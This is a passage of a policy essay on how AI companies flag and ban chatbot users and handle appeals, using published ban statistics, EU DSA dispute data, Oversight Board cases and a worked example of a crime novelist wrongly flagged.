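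Only confirmed violations should therefore restart the expiry period, and a message the normal filter would have let through shouldn't count. Under YouTube's gentler system, each strike expires 90 days after it was issued, so a second strike doesn't prolong the first. Such a system would limit the damage for the novelist.

It also matters whether the user knew about the first flag. Meta may count several posts as a single strike if it removes them at once without having notified the user each time. This is sensible because people can't respond to a warning they never received. If OpenAI flags the novelist in March and again in April without telling her, the second flag doesn't show that she ignored a warning.

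AI companies change their rules often, and a flag should end early, as soon as the behaviour behind it is allowed. YouTube applies its current rules when it reviews an appeal against a channel's termination, so a creator can benefit if YouTube has dropped the rule they broke.

### Permanent bans

A company that bans someone permanently assumes that the person's excess risk will never become small enough to ignore. The ban also prevents the company from finding out whether that is true, because a banned user can't build up a clean record.

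In June 2026, Meta's Oversight Board considered a permanent ban for the first time. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. His account had received numerous strikes in the previous year, and Meta had restricted it ten times. The board upheld the ban in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). But it criticised Meta for having no option for such serious cases between the ordinary strikes system and a permanent ban, and suggested that a long suspension with an end date may be fairer where there are mitigating factors.

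YouTube has started to soften its lifetime bans with a pilot programme that lets some creators ask for a new channel one year after it terminated their old one. Creators who get a new channel start without their old subscribers, but they can upload their old videos again if these follow the rules. YouTube considers how severe and persistent the violations were and whether the person might still harm others. It excludes some groups, such as people banned for copyright infringement.

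AI companies could copy this for most bans. Someone banned for repeated spam could return after a year with limited access, and the company would soon learn whether the risk had fallen. But if it readmitted someone who had planned a murder in detail, it might learn of its mistake only after someone had died. A ban with no end date is reasonable in that case, as long as the person can occasionally ask for a review.

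Such a review needs evidence, so before the company deletes the flagged chats, it should record what the user did and why that justified a ban, and let the user add their own version of events.

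## Do appeals correct wrong decisions?

Appeals correct some wrong decisions. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans after users appealed. But nobody can tell from the published figures how many wrong bans remain. Independent reviewers in Europe have rarely received the evidence they need to judge a suspended account. The figures also leave out people who don't know they have been flagged, such as a crime novelist with a hidden safety summary.

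### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it banned, the number of appeals it received and the number of bans it overturned. The last three columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
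| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Neither the 10.6% nor the last column's figure of fewer than four in 1,000 bans measures how often Anthropic's bans are mistaken.

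The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, about one banned account in 29. Mistaken bans are probably overrepresented among appeals, because a novelist who has lost years of research has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer with a hundred accounts will probably open new ones instead. But some wrongly banned people don't appeal, because they hardly used their free account or don't expect anyone to listen.

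The reasons for the bans matter too, but Anthropic doesn't break its totals down by reason. In August 2025, Anthropic attributed the bans to violations of its usage policy, which covers what people do with Claude. By January 2026, it also listed violations of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have been describing an existing practice more fully, or it may have started to count more kinds of bans. Either way, the 11.4 million could include a great many accounts that Anthropic closed because of the user's location, and few of those cases would resemble a dispute about a novel.

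Finally, Anthropic judges the appeals itself, so the novelist counts as correctly banned if a reviewer wrongly rejects her appeal, and a stalker's ban counts as a corrected mistake if a reviewer wrongly lets him back in.

Two hypothetical scenarios show how little readers can infer from the totals. Both match Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 and assume that reviewers never restore a correctly banned account.

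| | Few mistakes, good reviewers | Many mistakes, poor reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned by mistake | 60,000 (0.5% of bans) | 1,000,000 (8.8% of bans) |
| Appeals from wrongly banned users | 48,000 | 200,000 |
| Appeals from correctly banned users | 350,000 | 198,000 |
| Bans overturned | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Mistakes left uncorrected | 18,000 | 958,000 |

The appeals process corrects 70% of all mistakes in the first scenario and about 4% in the second. The second scenario is probably too pessimistic, but the published totals don't rule it out.

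The jump in successful appeals is also hard to interpret. Between 3% and 4% of appeals succeeded in each of three periods, then the share more than tripled while the number of bans rose almost eightfold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more careful or more lenient. A single faulty rule could also explain the jump. If about 30,000 of the 398,000 appeals came from people banned under that rule, and Anthropic restored all their accounts, the other appeals could have succeeded at the old rate of 3.3%. Anthropic has published these counts since its report for the second half of 2024 but has not explained the changes between periods.

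### Appeals at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has headline figures for government requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI and Anthropic also file data on complaints under the DSA, in separate spreadsheets that follow an official template. Anthropic calls the template "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai" and fills it in only for the features it considers subject to the law. OpenAI records some warnings as suspensions, so dividing its complaints by its suspensions doesn't give the share of banned users who appealed.

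OpenAI has published more about its procedure than its results. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers 2024, describes an automated system that keeps a history of each account's violations, sends warnings and can eventually close the account. Trained human reviewers typically identify the individual violations, and a person also hears the appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) promises less. It says the company "may notify" users of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision, but doesn't say that a person will hear the appeal. It also warns that OpenAI may act against people who misuse the complaints process.

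An appeal of a single violation may not correct a mistake repeated throughout a user's history. Suppose OpenAI closes the novelist's account after her fifth violation, and her appeal covers only the fifth. A reviewer might reasonably find that message suspicious given the previous four, even if all five violations came from the same misunderstanding about her book. The reviewer would have to review all five violations to correct the mistake.

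In June 2026, OpenAI had to correct a large error. Its status page reported that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" and that OpenAI was restoring access. According to a timeline kept by the outage tracker Pingoru (2026), OpenAI started investigating early in the afternoon of 5 June (UTC) and identified the mistaken suspensions within two hours. Fixing a systematic error this way is much better than waiting for each user to complain, and the case supports Evelyn Douek's argument that companies should look for faults in the system.

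People who appealed early may have been worse off than people who didn't appeal. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Madbaron (2026) wrote that OpenAI restored the accounts of people who hadn't appealed, while his own early appeal had already ended in a final rejection. He quoted an email in which support staff said they could not override or re-review a final decision, and acknowledged how frustrating this was if the appeal came "before a broader fix was in place".

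OpenAI disputed part of his story in its forum reply, saying that his ban came a day before the mass error and that a specialised team had reviewed his case manually. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the ban. But OpenAI also confirmed that support staff could not reverse a final decision or start a second review, which is a serious flaw in the procedure. If a company discovers after an appeal that its classifier was faulty, rejected appeals should be among the first decisions it reopens.

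Another user, rvarella, had the same trouble with a ban email dated 5 June, the day of the error. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella wrote that the appeal got an automated rejection. Support staff suggested appealing again, but rvarella found that the system didn't allow it. Staff then wrote that the appropriate team had reviewed the account, that the outcome was unchanged and that they couldn't say more about the decision. They referred rvarella to OpenAI's privacy portal for a copy of the data. The ban may have been justified, since not every ban that day came from the error. But rvarella said the accusation made no sense to them, and a user who doesn't understand an accusation can do little in an appeal except deny it.

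A new wave of complaints followed in November 2026. *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, described a subscriber to the $200-a-month plan whose account OpenAI had closed because of a suspected link to another banned account. The user denied ever having a second account and said OpenAI rejected the appeal in about an hour. The speed doesn't prove that software made the decision, since a person could compare the payment details of two accounts in that time. But a user can hardly disprove a link without knowing which account the company means and what connects the two.

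These reports are hard to weigh. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) called them unverified, and many of the people affected may have broken the rules. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from another Chinese technology publication, found that the closures seemed concentrated among accounts that people had shared, resold or used to pass on access to others. It also describes an earlier, successful appeal by a security researcher whom OpenAI had banned for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from the finished product). Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account, apologised and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

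### Complaints to large platforms in the EU

Social networks and online shops have published far more data on appeals than AI companies have, because the DSA requires it. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Nearly all moderation decisions (99% in the first half of 2025) enforced the platforms' own rules rather than national or EU law. Most chatbot flags also enforce the company's own rules.

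The average reversal rate of 30% is about three times Anthropic's latest rate, but rates differ greatly between companies. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis on a personal website, compiled the largest services' official reports for the second half of 2025.

| Service | Complaints | Share reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
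| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |

Overall, the services that disclosed outcomes reversed 39.1% of complaints. If every complaint about Google Search had failed, the figure would be 28%.

The reversal rate is a weaker measure of error than the analysis implies by calling it the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate" in the DSA reports. TikTok's rate is almost five times YouTube's, but this doesn't mean that TikTok makes five times as many mistakes. TikTok may remove posts more hastily, but it may also be readier to admit errors, or YouTube may receive more hopeless complaints. A platform that rejected every appeal without reading it would have a reversal rate of zero, however many mistakes it had made.

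The approval rate for appeals depends on whether duplicates are counted. Tumblr's owner, Automattic, approved 42% of EU users' appeals in the second half of 2025, close to the 43% in its *Report Appeals* for the first half. But these totals include duplicates, which fell from 19% of appeals to 10%. Without them, the approval rate fell from about 52% to 47%. An AI company could report a low success rate just because its users submit the same appeal three times.

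The DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file clearly unfounded ones. The large services did this about 1.65 million times in six months, including 1.52 million times on YouTube. Some limit is necessary, but under a similar rule for AI assistants, a toxicologist whose work keeps triggering the same classifier could get a second flag for repeatedly appealing.

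Regulators have started to check whether these systems work. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), reported that its 2025 investigations focused mainly on how platforms handle reports of illegal content, the reasons they give for decisions and their internal complaint systems.

### Suspended accounts and missing evidence

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body, but few do. In the second half of 2025, these bodies received 14,989 disputes about the largest services, roughly one for every 3,000 complaints that those services decided themselves.

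One of the bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It is free for users and took 65 days on average to issue a decision. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 is the most relevant evidence for persistent flags, because it separates suspended accounts from removed posts.

The centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and these quickly became its most common kind. By March 2026, it had received more than 14,000 such requests, of which more than 5,000 were within its scope. It excludes cases involving hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright and child sexual abuse material, so someone banned for what a hacker posted can't get help there.

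For each eligible case, the centre asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension. The centre got the relevant content and could make a real decision in fewer than 150 cases, or under 3%. It sided with the user in 35% of those cases, or about 50 people.

In one case, TikTok had suspended a Dutch user over a post that praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. After reading the post, the centre agreed that it promoted violence. In another, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, but the centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended restoring the post and removing the strike from the account, and TikTok did both. Removing the strike mattered because it would have counted against the user if they made a mistake later.

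In the other 97% of cases, the centre had nothing to review. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, although users had supplied the details that the centre and the platforms had agreed were enough to identify it. Some sent the short biography from the user's profile instead. Others argued, incorrectly in the centre's view, that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside the DSA's rules on independent review. Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

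The platforms may have had better reasons in some cases. YouTube, which at first sent almost nothing, said that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first posts. Privacy would be a bigger obstacle for a chatbot company, since people tell ChatGPT things they would never post on YouTube. To address this, the company could ask the user's permission before sharing the chats.

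But the missing evidence also casts doubt on the platforms' own appeals. If a company really can't find the post that led to a ban, its staff probably didn't have the post to read when the user first complained.

Even if companies cooperated fully, the centre would need to change its procedure for chatbot flags. A reviewer may need only one post to judge whether a user praised violence. But the novelist's flag rests on thirty questions asked over three weeks, and the last question could easily look alarming to a reviewer who hadn't seen the others or the manuscript.

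### What a default decision proves

Appeals Centre Europe may issue a default decision in the user's favour if a platform doesn't provide the content within 30 days. It issued 7,378 default decisions in the year to March 2026, or 72% of all its decisions. Most were in disputes about suspended accounts.

A default decision means the platform failed to supply the evidence, so nobody has reviewed whether the suspension was wrong. The user can show that an independent body decided in their favour, but not that they followed the rules, and the platform is free to leave the account closed. The centre hears every week from people who feel let down by this, and agrees they have reason to.

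Counting default decisions as wins also inflates users' success rate. With defaults included, users won 88% of the centre's decisions. They won 59% of the cases it reviewed, which include complaints about posts that a platform refused to remove. For suspended accounts, the figure was 35%.

Even the 35% may be misleading, because the platforms in effect chose which cases the centre could review. They may have sent the clearest violations, which would make their decisions look better than they are, or just the posts that were easiest to find. Because we don't know which, the share of eligible suspensions that were wrong could be anywhere from about 1%, if every suspension the centre couldn't review was correct, to about 98%, if none was.

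The same doubt applies to other high figures. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found that outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the disputes they decided in the second half of 2025. The paper suggests that only strong cases get that far, or that platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions. Default decisions probably explain much of the high rate. The European Commission's figure for the first half of 2025, before most of the suspension cases arrived, was only 52%, from about 1,800 disputes.

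American credit bureaus must delete what they can't verify. Applying that rule to flags would give companies a reason to produce their evidence. But it would be dangerous for flags about planned violence, because a lost file could put a would-be attacker back on the service. If a company can't verify such a flag, it should have to investigate again instead of lifting the ban.

### Do platforms follow the decisions?

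An independent decision helps the user only if the platform carries it out. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, systematically tracks whether platforms do so. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and three others, reports its results for 2025. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so all five have an interest in showing that the system is useful.

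User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. Missing evidence also strongly affected this rate. Where a platform should have supplied a restricted post, 66% of the decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user. When User Rights carried out a substantive legal review, it still disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of cases.

In 64.9% of cases, the platform treated the content as User Rights recommended. That figure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

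The law is the same for all three companies, so the difference suggests that a non-binding decision works well when a company is willing to cooperate and achieves very little otherwise. A novelist who wins a dispute against an AI company wouldn't know in advance whether it would cooperate, unless the company published its compliance rate.

User Rights starts each case by sending the user's explanation to the platform and inviting it to reconsider. In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform reversed its decision at this stage, before User Rights had ruled. The rate ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. CEAH, a second dispute body, recorded the same outcome in 16 of its 165 concluded cases.

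These early reversals don't show that a third of the original decisions were wrong, since a platform may give in to avoid a dispute. But they suggest that a simple review can achieve a lot, in which someone reads the user's explanation alongside the original decision, knowing that an outsider may check the answer. That could be enough for the novelist, who needs a person to connect her questions with her manuscript.

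### The Oversight Board's first account ban

Meta's Oversight Board spent its first years reviewing individual posts. In June 2026, it upheld Meta's ban on a user who had threatened a journalist but was much more critical of how Meta handles bans in general.

Meta referred the case to the Board, rather than the user appealing. The Board received a statement from the journalist but none from the man who had lost his account. Under the Board's current rules, people whose accounts Meta disables can't bring their own cases. The evidence against this user was strong enough that a statement from him might not have changed the result. But a body that reviews only the bans a company selects can't find out how often the company bans people wrongly.

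The Oversight Board also received more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who said that Meta had banned them wrongly or without a reason they could understand. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Some reported that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. People with a grievance are the most likely to write in, and the Board acknowledges that the accounts of rapid rejections are anecdotal. Still, wrongful bans for child sexual exploitation deserve special attention, because few false accusations are more damaging.

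Meta bans some accounts after a single severe violation and others after a series of strikes. Users who accumulate strikes get warnings and chances to object before they are banned, but users banned immediately get their first chance to object on appeal. The Oversight Board wants companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially for immediate bans.

The Board also argues that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same decision through the same automated process. It proposes that companies let users give written reasons and make sure the review takes them into account. It also suggests offering labels such as "it's satire". A chatbot company could add labels for fiction, security research or medical work. Users could easily abuse a label alone, but it would help the reviewer know what evidence to look for.

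The journalist's experience shows a limit of appeals. Meta missed both threats when the man posted them and acted only after she complained to employees she knew. An appeals process for banned users would never have found that mistake, because people who benefit from a missed violation don't appeal. A company that judges its system only by successful appeals will learn about users it wrongly flagged, such as novelists, without learning about the poisoners it missed.

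The Board also wants social media companies to share information about accounts that make credible threats of violence. Its proposed programme includes channels for people at high risk and guidance on telling real threats from rhetoric, but no procedure for withdrawing a warning after a successful appeal.

The Board asks companies to report immediate bans separately from bans after repeated violations, and to say which rules led to the immediate ones, so that enforcement is easier to judge. It also wants figures for bans that followed a government request and bans that the company referred to the police, as well as breakdowns by region and language. Anthropic publishes only a single total of 11.4 million. With a breakdown, readers could at least distinguish people banned over their conversations from people banned over their location.

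To measure the error rate, trained reviewers could examine a random sample of a company's bans, including those that nobody appealed, without knowing the outcome of any earlier review. If they checked 1,000 bans and found 20 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 1% and 3%. If that range held for Anthropic's latest total, the company would have wrongly banned about 110,000 to 340,000 accounts, compared with the 42,000 it restored. A second sample, drawn only from rejected appeals, would show how often those rejections were wrong.

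## What would a full procedure look like?

People can't appeal a flag they don't know about, so a full procedure has to begin with notice and continue until someone checks that any correction worked. Its requirements should be light when a flag makes ChatGPT slightly more guarded, and much stricter when a flag closes an account or is passed to the police. The workload is manageable, since Anthropic could have spent 15 minutes on every appeal it received in the first half of 2026 with about 110 full-time reviewers.

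### A procedure graded by consequence

The table sets out one possible design.

| What the flag does | Notice | Access | Correction | Expiry | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes answers more cautious | All users learn that such notes exist; notice of a violence note comes after it lapses | Mental-health notes at any time; violence notes after they lapse | Any user can add context, which the model reads with the note | Mental-health notes on a published date; violence notes at a set review, unless someone justifies keeping them | Random audits; a person on request |
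| Applies stricter filters or a weaker model | Category and end date, at the start | The stored note and its dates, without detection details | Added context; removal if mistaken | Six months for a first minor violation; only confirmed violations extend it | A person, within two weeks |
| Infers a status, such as age | Immediate and complete | Current status, in settings | Proof, with more than one way to give it | On proof | A person, if the automated check fails |
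| Bans the account | Immediate, with the rule and a summary of the conduct | The violations and chats behind the ban, plus an export | Any mistaken violation, including old ones | Chance to return after a year, except in the gravest cases | Someone who didn't decide on the ban, within 30 days; then an outside body |
| Leads to a report outside the company | Police: after 90 days by default. Parents or contacts: normally before the company contacts them | A copy of what the company sent, once notice is safe | Goes to everyone who received the report | A set date for asking the police what they found | A second person beforehand, unless the danger is immediate; an independent reviewer during any secrecy |

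The review deadlines are rough choices. An AI company that holds the evidence itself shouldn't need longer than the 30 days American credit bureaus normally get.

A flag's effect should decide which row applies, whatever the company calls the flag. If a reviewer relies on an old safety summary when banning the crime novelist, the novelist should be able to contest the summary when she appeals the ban.

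The first row gives the weakest protection. Someone with a mistaken note about violence might not learn of it for months. They depend on the company to look for its own mistakes, so the row includes audits.

### How existing proposals compare

Human rights groups and academics launched the Santa Clara Principles for social media in 2018 and expanded them in 2021. They cover any enforcement action against a user's posts or account, including making posts harder to find. Under the principles, a company should send the user a notice that identifies the content, the rule it broke and how the company detected it. Users should still be able to read the notice after losing their account. Appeals should go to someone who took no part in the original decision and who knows the user's language and cultural context. That person should consider new information and give reasons for the decision.

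Most of this would work well for chatbot bans. But the Principles apply only when a company acts against someone for breaking its rules, so they would cover Anthropic's stricter filters but not a safety summary or an age estimate. They also include no expiry periods or right to correct a stored judgement. Their notice rule may require too much disclosure for some AI flags, since telling an attacker which message triggered a cybersecurity check could help them reword it.

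Twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Reddit, endorsed the Santa Clara Principles, but the Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* concedes that "very few platforms followed through on these commitments". The coalition behind the Principles now wants companies to publish plans with target dates and report progress every six months. AI companies that promise due process should do the same.

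Two campaigns aimed at AI companies focus on bans. The student-led No AI Lockout demands clear reasons, human review, warnings where appropriate, access to data after a ban and a path to reinstatement. It began with a paying Claude user in California. According to his family, he waited three to four weeks for a decision on his appeal, and the reply cited a violation of the usage policy without identifying the rule or the conduct. Anthropic's side isn't public. *Petition Calls for Anthropic to Implement Fair Account Ban Appeals Process*, by gck1, summarises the second campaign, which wants Anthropic to review bans manually and restore legitimate accounts.

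No AI Lockout's five demands are sensible, but they cover what happens after a user is locked out. They would do little for a novelist who still has her account but gets vaguer answers.

In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, who have worked on platform safety, call for human review before a permanent ban, but only for established accounts run by a person. They explain that one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second, so companies may need to ban those in bulk. They also suggest temporary restrictions during an appeal and a portal where banned users can follow its progress.

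Meta's Oversight Board proposes a similar dashboard, with a downloadable list of past violations and pending appeals. It also suggests putting accounts into read-only mode for a set period as a penalty short of a ban. That would suit AI assistants well, because the novelist could reread her plot discussions but not ask anything new. McConnell, a member of the Board, describes such reforms as basic customer service in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. The Board offered them as guiding principles in a pilot case and made no formal recommendations.

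### One flag from March to April

Suppose OpenAI adopted the procedure in the table, and the novelist still shares her account with her husband, the nurse.

On 1 March 2027, a classifier flags her latest draft chapters for possible violence. The system stores a note, "Asked repeatedly about fatal doses and poisons a coroner would miss", and applies stricter filters. The next day, a reviewer looks at the passages that triggered the classifier. They don't mention a real victim, so the reviewer decides it is safe to tell her about the flag. But the passages read like instructions out of context, so the reviewer leaves the filters on.

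That afternoon she gets a notice that stricter filters will apply until 1 September because of possible violence, with instructions for responding. On 3 March she asks for the record, and two days later she receives the note and the dates of the conversations behind it. She sees that the note leaves out her novel and that the questions about fatal doses were her husband's.

On 8 March she adds an explanation and uploads four chapters, along with drafts from the previous autumn. OpenAI immediately attaches the explanation to the note, so ChatGPT and any reviewer will read the two together.

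A second reviewer takes the case on 12 March and reads the full conversations, including ChatGPT's replies, alongside the chapters. Someone planning a murder could also be writing a novel, so the reviewer looks for anything the book doesn't explain, such as questions about a neighbour's daily routine or where to buy a poison that week. The reviewer finds nothing like that and gives the novelist a decision in her favour, with reasons.

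On 15 March OpenAI lifts the filters. It corrects the note instead of deleting it, so that her next chapter doesn't bring the old note back. With her agreement, the new note reads "Writes crime fiction; a reviewer found that her questions about poisons were research." If the classifier reacts to the same subject again, a person has to review the case before OpenAI takes any action on her account. A question about poisoning a real neighbour would still count as new evidence.

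OpenAI still has to check that ChatGPT's answers have changed. It writes ten questions, including one about her father's heart medication, and asks each one 20 times on each of three test copies of her account. One copy has the old note, one has the corrected note and one has no note. If ChatGPT withholds details in 120 of the 200 answers with the old note, 32 with the corrected note and 30 with no note, the correction has worked. If it still withholds details in 110 answers with the corrected note, the old note might be stored somewhere else in the system, or the model might be reacting to the word "poisons" and ignoring the rest of the note.

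OpenAI repeats the test on 15 April, because a system that writes notes from old chats could recreate the mistake.

### What the company and the user need to keep

The second reviewer could clear the novelist only because OpenAI still had her conversations. Europe's dispute bodies often can't review a suspension because the platform doesn't supply the post that led to it. An AI company should keep both sides of the flagged conversations, every version of the note, the rule that applied at the time and the reasons for each decision.

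It should also record the score, the threshold and the classifier's version. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which scores from Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic text, varied significantly over time. Running a current classifier on an old chat may therefore not show why the company flagged it.

All this material is sensitive, so only people working on that flag should be able to open it. The company should keep it until the flag has ended and the time for an appeal has passed, then delete the chats and the score together, so that no accusation stays on file after the evidence for it is gone.

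An exported archive protects users if the company loses or deletes their data. It also limits the harm of a ban, since the novelist would keep her plot discussions and could give them to another assistant. Anthropic's export option for banned users partly meets one of No AI Lockout's demands. The man whose case started the campaign reportedly could not export his chats.

Exporting from ChatGPT is harder for someone who has lost access. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export can take seven days to arrive, the link expires after 24 hours, and users have to be signed in to the account that requested it. If OpenAI banned the novelist while she was waiting, she might receive a link she couldn't use. The page directs people who can't sign in to OpenAI's privacy portal, but it doesn't mention bans. She should export her chats regularly while she still has access.

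She should also save her user ID, because OpenAI asks for it in an appeal.

A reviewer might reasonably worry that a user had edited her exported chats. The company could solve this by keeping a digital fingerprint of each export, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered it. She could then prove her copy was genuine even after the company had deleted the chats.

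### What it would cost

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 99,500 hours. If a full-time reviewer works about 900 hours in six months, this would require about 110 reviewers. At an assumed $50 an hour, the reviews would cost about $5 million, or $12.50 per appeal. Anthropic restored 42,000 accounts, so the total would have been about 2.4 hours of reviewing per restored account.

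The table compares this with other workloads, using Anthropic's figures for the same six months.

| Work | Cases | Time per case | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every appeal | 398,000 | 15 minutes | 99,500 | 110 |
| Review every ban before it takes effect | 11.4 million | 15 minutes | 2.85 million | 3,200 |
| Review one ban in ten before it takes effect | 1.14 million | 15 minutes | 285,000 | 320 |
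| Handle ten times as many appeals, settling 90% quickly | 3.98 million | 1 minute for 90%, 15 for the rest | 159,000 | 180 |
| Audit 1,000 random flags, with two reviewers each | 1,000 | 30 minutes in total | 500 | Less than 1 |

Manual review of every ban would be very expensive, and reviewers would probably spend much of their time on spam accounts and users in unsupported countries. Limiting review to established accounts, as Skeadas and colleagues do, makes more sense. The 10% in the third row is illustrative, because Anthropic doesn't publish how many of its bans affect such accounts.

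Fifteen minutes is generous for a dispute about someone's location but too short for the novelist's case, with its thirty questions and four chapters. If a tenth of the appeals took an hour, Anthropic would need about 144 reviewers instead of 110. Reviewing stricter filters and safety notes would require even more reviewers, and neither company publishes how many of these measures it imposes.

### What a random audit adds

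Unlike the success rate of appeals, a random audit can show how often flags are wrong. Suppose a company picks 1,000 flags at random, has people review them again and finds that 80 were mistaken. The estimated error rate, p, is 8%. With n flags in the sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/1,000) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 6.3% and 9.7%. The margin of error would be almost the same whether the company had placed 100,000 flags or 11 million, so the audit would be practical even for a very large service.

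The margin of error doesn't account for the auditors' mistakes. Suppose they recognise 90% of the mistaken flags but also wrongly reject 3% of the correct ones. If they call 8% of all flags mistaken, the true rate is (0.08 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or about 5.7%, which is outside the original range. The company can estimate its auditors' accuracy by including cases whose answers it already knows.

A sample of 1,000 may also be too small to reveal bias. If only 100 of the flags belong to speakers of one dialect, the margin of error for that group is about 5.3 percentage points. A company that wants to compare dialects should draw a larger sample from each.

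Safety summaries need audits more than bans do, because the users they describe don't know to complain. An audit can also reveal a common cause of mistakes. If 50 of the 80 mistakes it found involved fiction, the company could fix the classifier and recheck similar flags, which would help novelists who never asked for a review.

However, auditing flags doesn't show how many dangerous people the company missed. If one user in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged users would probably contain none. To check the sample, the company would also have to read the private chats of people it had no reason to suspect.

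### Would abusers flood the system?

Some would certainly try, but Anthropic received only about 3.5 appeals per 100 bans in the first half of 2026. The fourth row of the cost table suggests that even a tenfold increase would be manageable if staff could settle most appeals quickly. A company could allow one appeal per decision, and another if the user has new evidence or the company finds a fault in its system. It could also group identical appeals and reject them together.

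Giving established accounts priority in review would also help. Skeadas and colleagues argue that account holders "earn" the right to a fair procedure through the effort they put in. Effort is a practical basis for rationing reviewers' time but a poor basis for deciding who deserves a fair procedure, because the novelist could be wrongly banned on her first day. New users should still get a short review, and the company should audit a sample of the appeals it quickly rejects.

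AI models could sort some of the appeals. Kath and colleagues describe systems in which a model summarises the evidence and the user's explanation so that human reviewers can concentrate on hard cases. But they report that models tend to flag harmless text about historical violence, medical terms and fictional weapons. A model with that weakness could easily missort the novelist's appeal. They also cite research in which apologetic wording made an AI judge rate a response as safer, so a spammer might improve their chances by apologising. A person should make the final decision to reject an appeal from an established user.

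### Would reviewers read more private chats?

Reviewers would have to read some of a user's conversations to decide an appeal, which is mostly acceptable because the user has asked for the review. The reviewer should normally see only the flagged conversations and any others the user chooses to add. They should not look for or punish other offences, unless they find evidence of serious danger to someone. A user who feared punishment for an unrelated chat about a pirated film might not appeal at all.

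Audits are harder to justify, because the people whose chats are read haven't agreed to that. The company should tell all users that audits happen, remove names where possible and use reviewers who can't impose penalties. Reading 1,000 people's flagged chats intrudes on their privacy, but otherwise the company would keep acting on notes about many more people without knowing how often those notes were wrong.

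Collecting less data would protect privacy better than any rule about reviewers. Akpinar and colleagues monitor the assistant's responses instead of users' messages, partly to limit the handling of sensitive user text. Their first-stage classifier reduced the number of checks by a language model by 97.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
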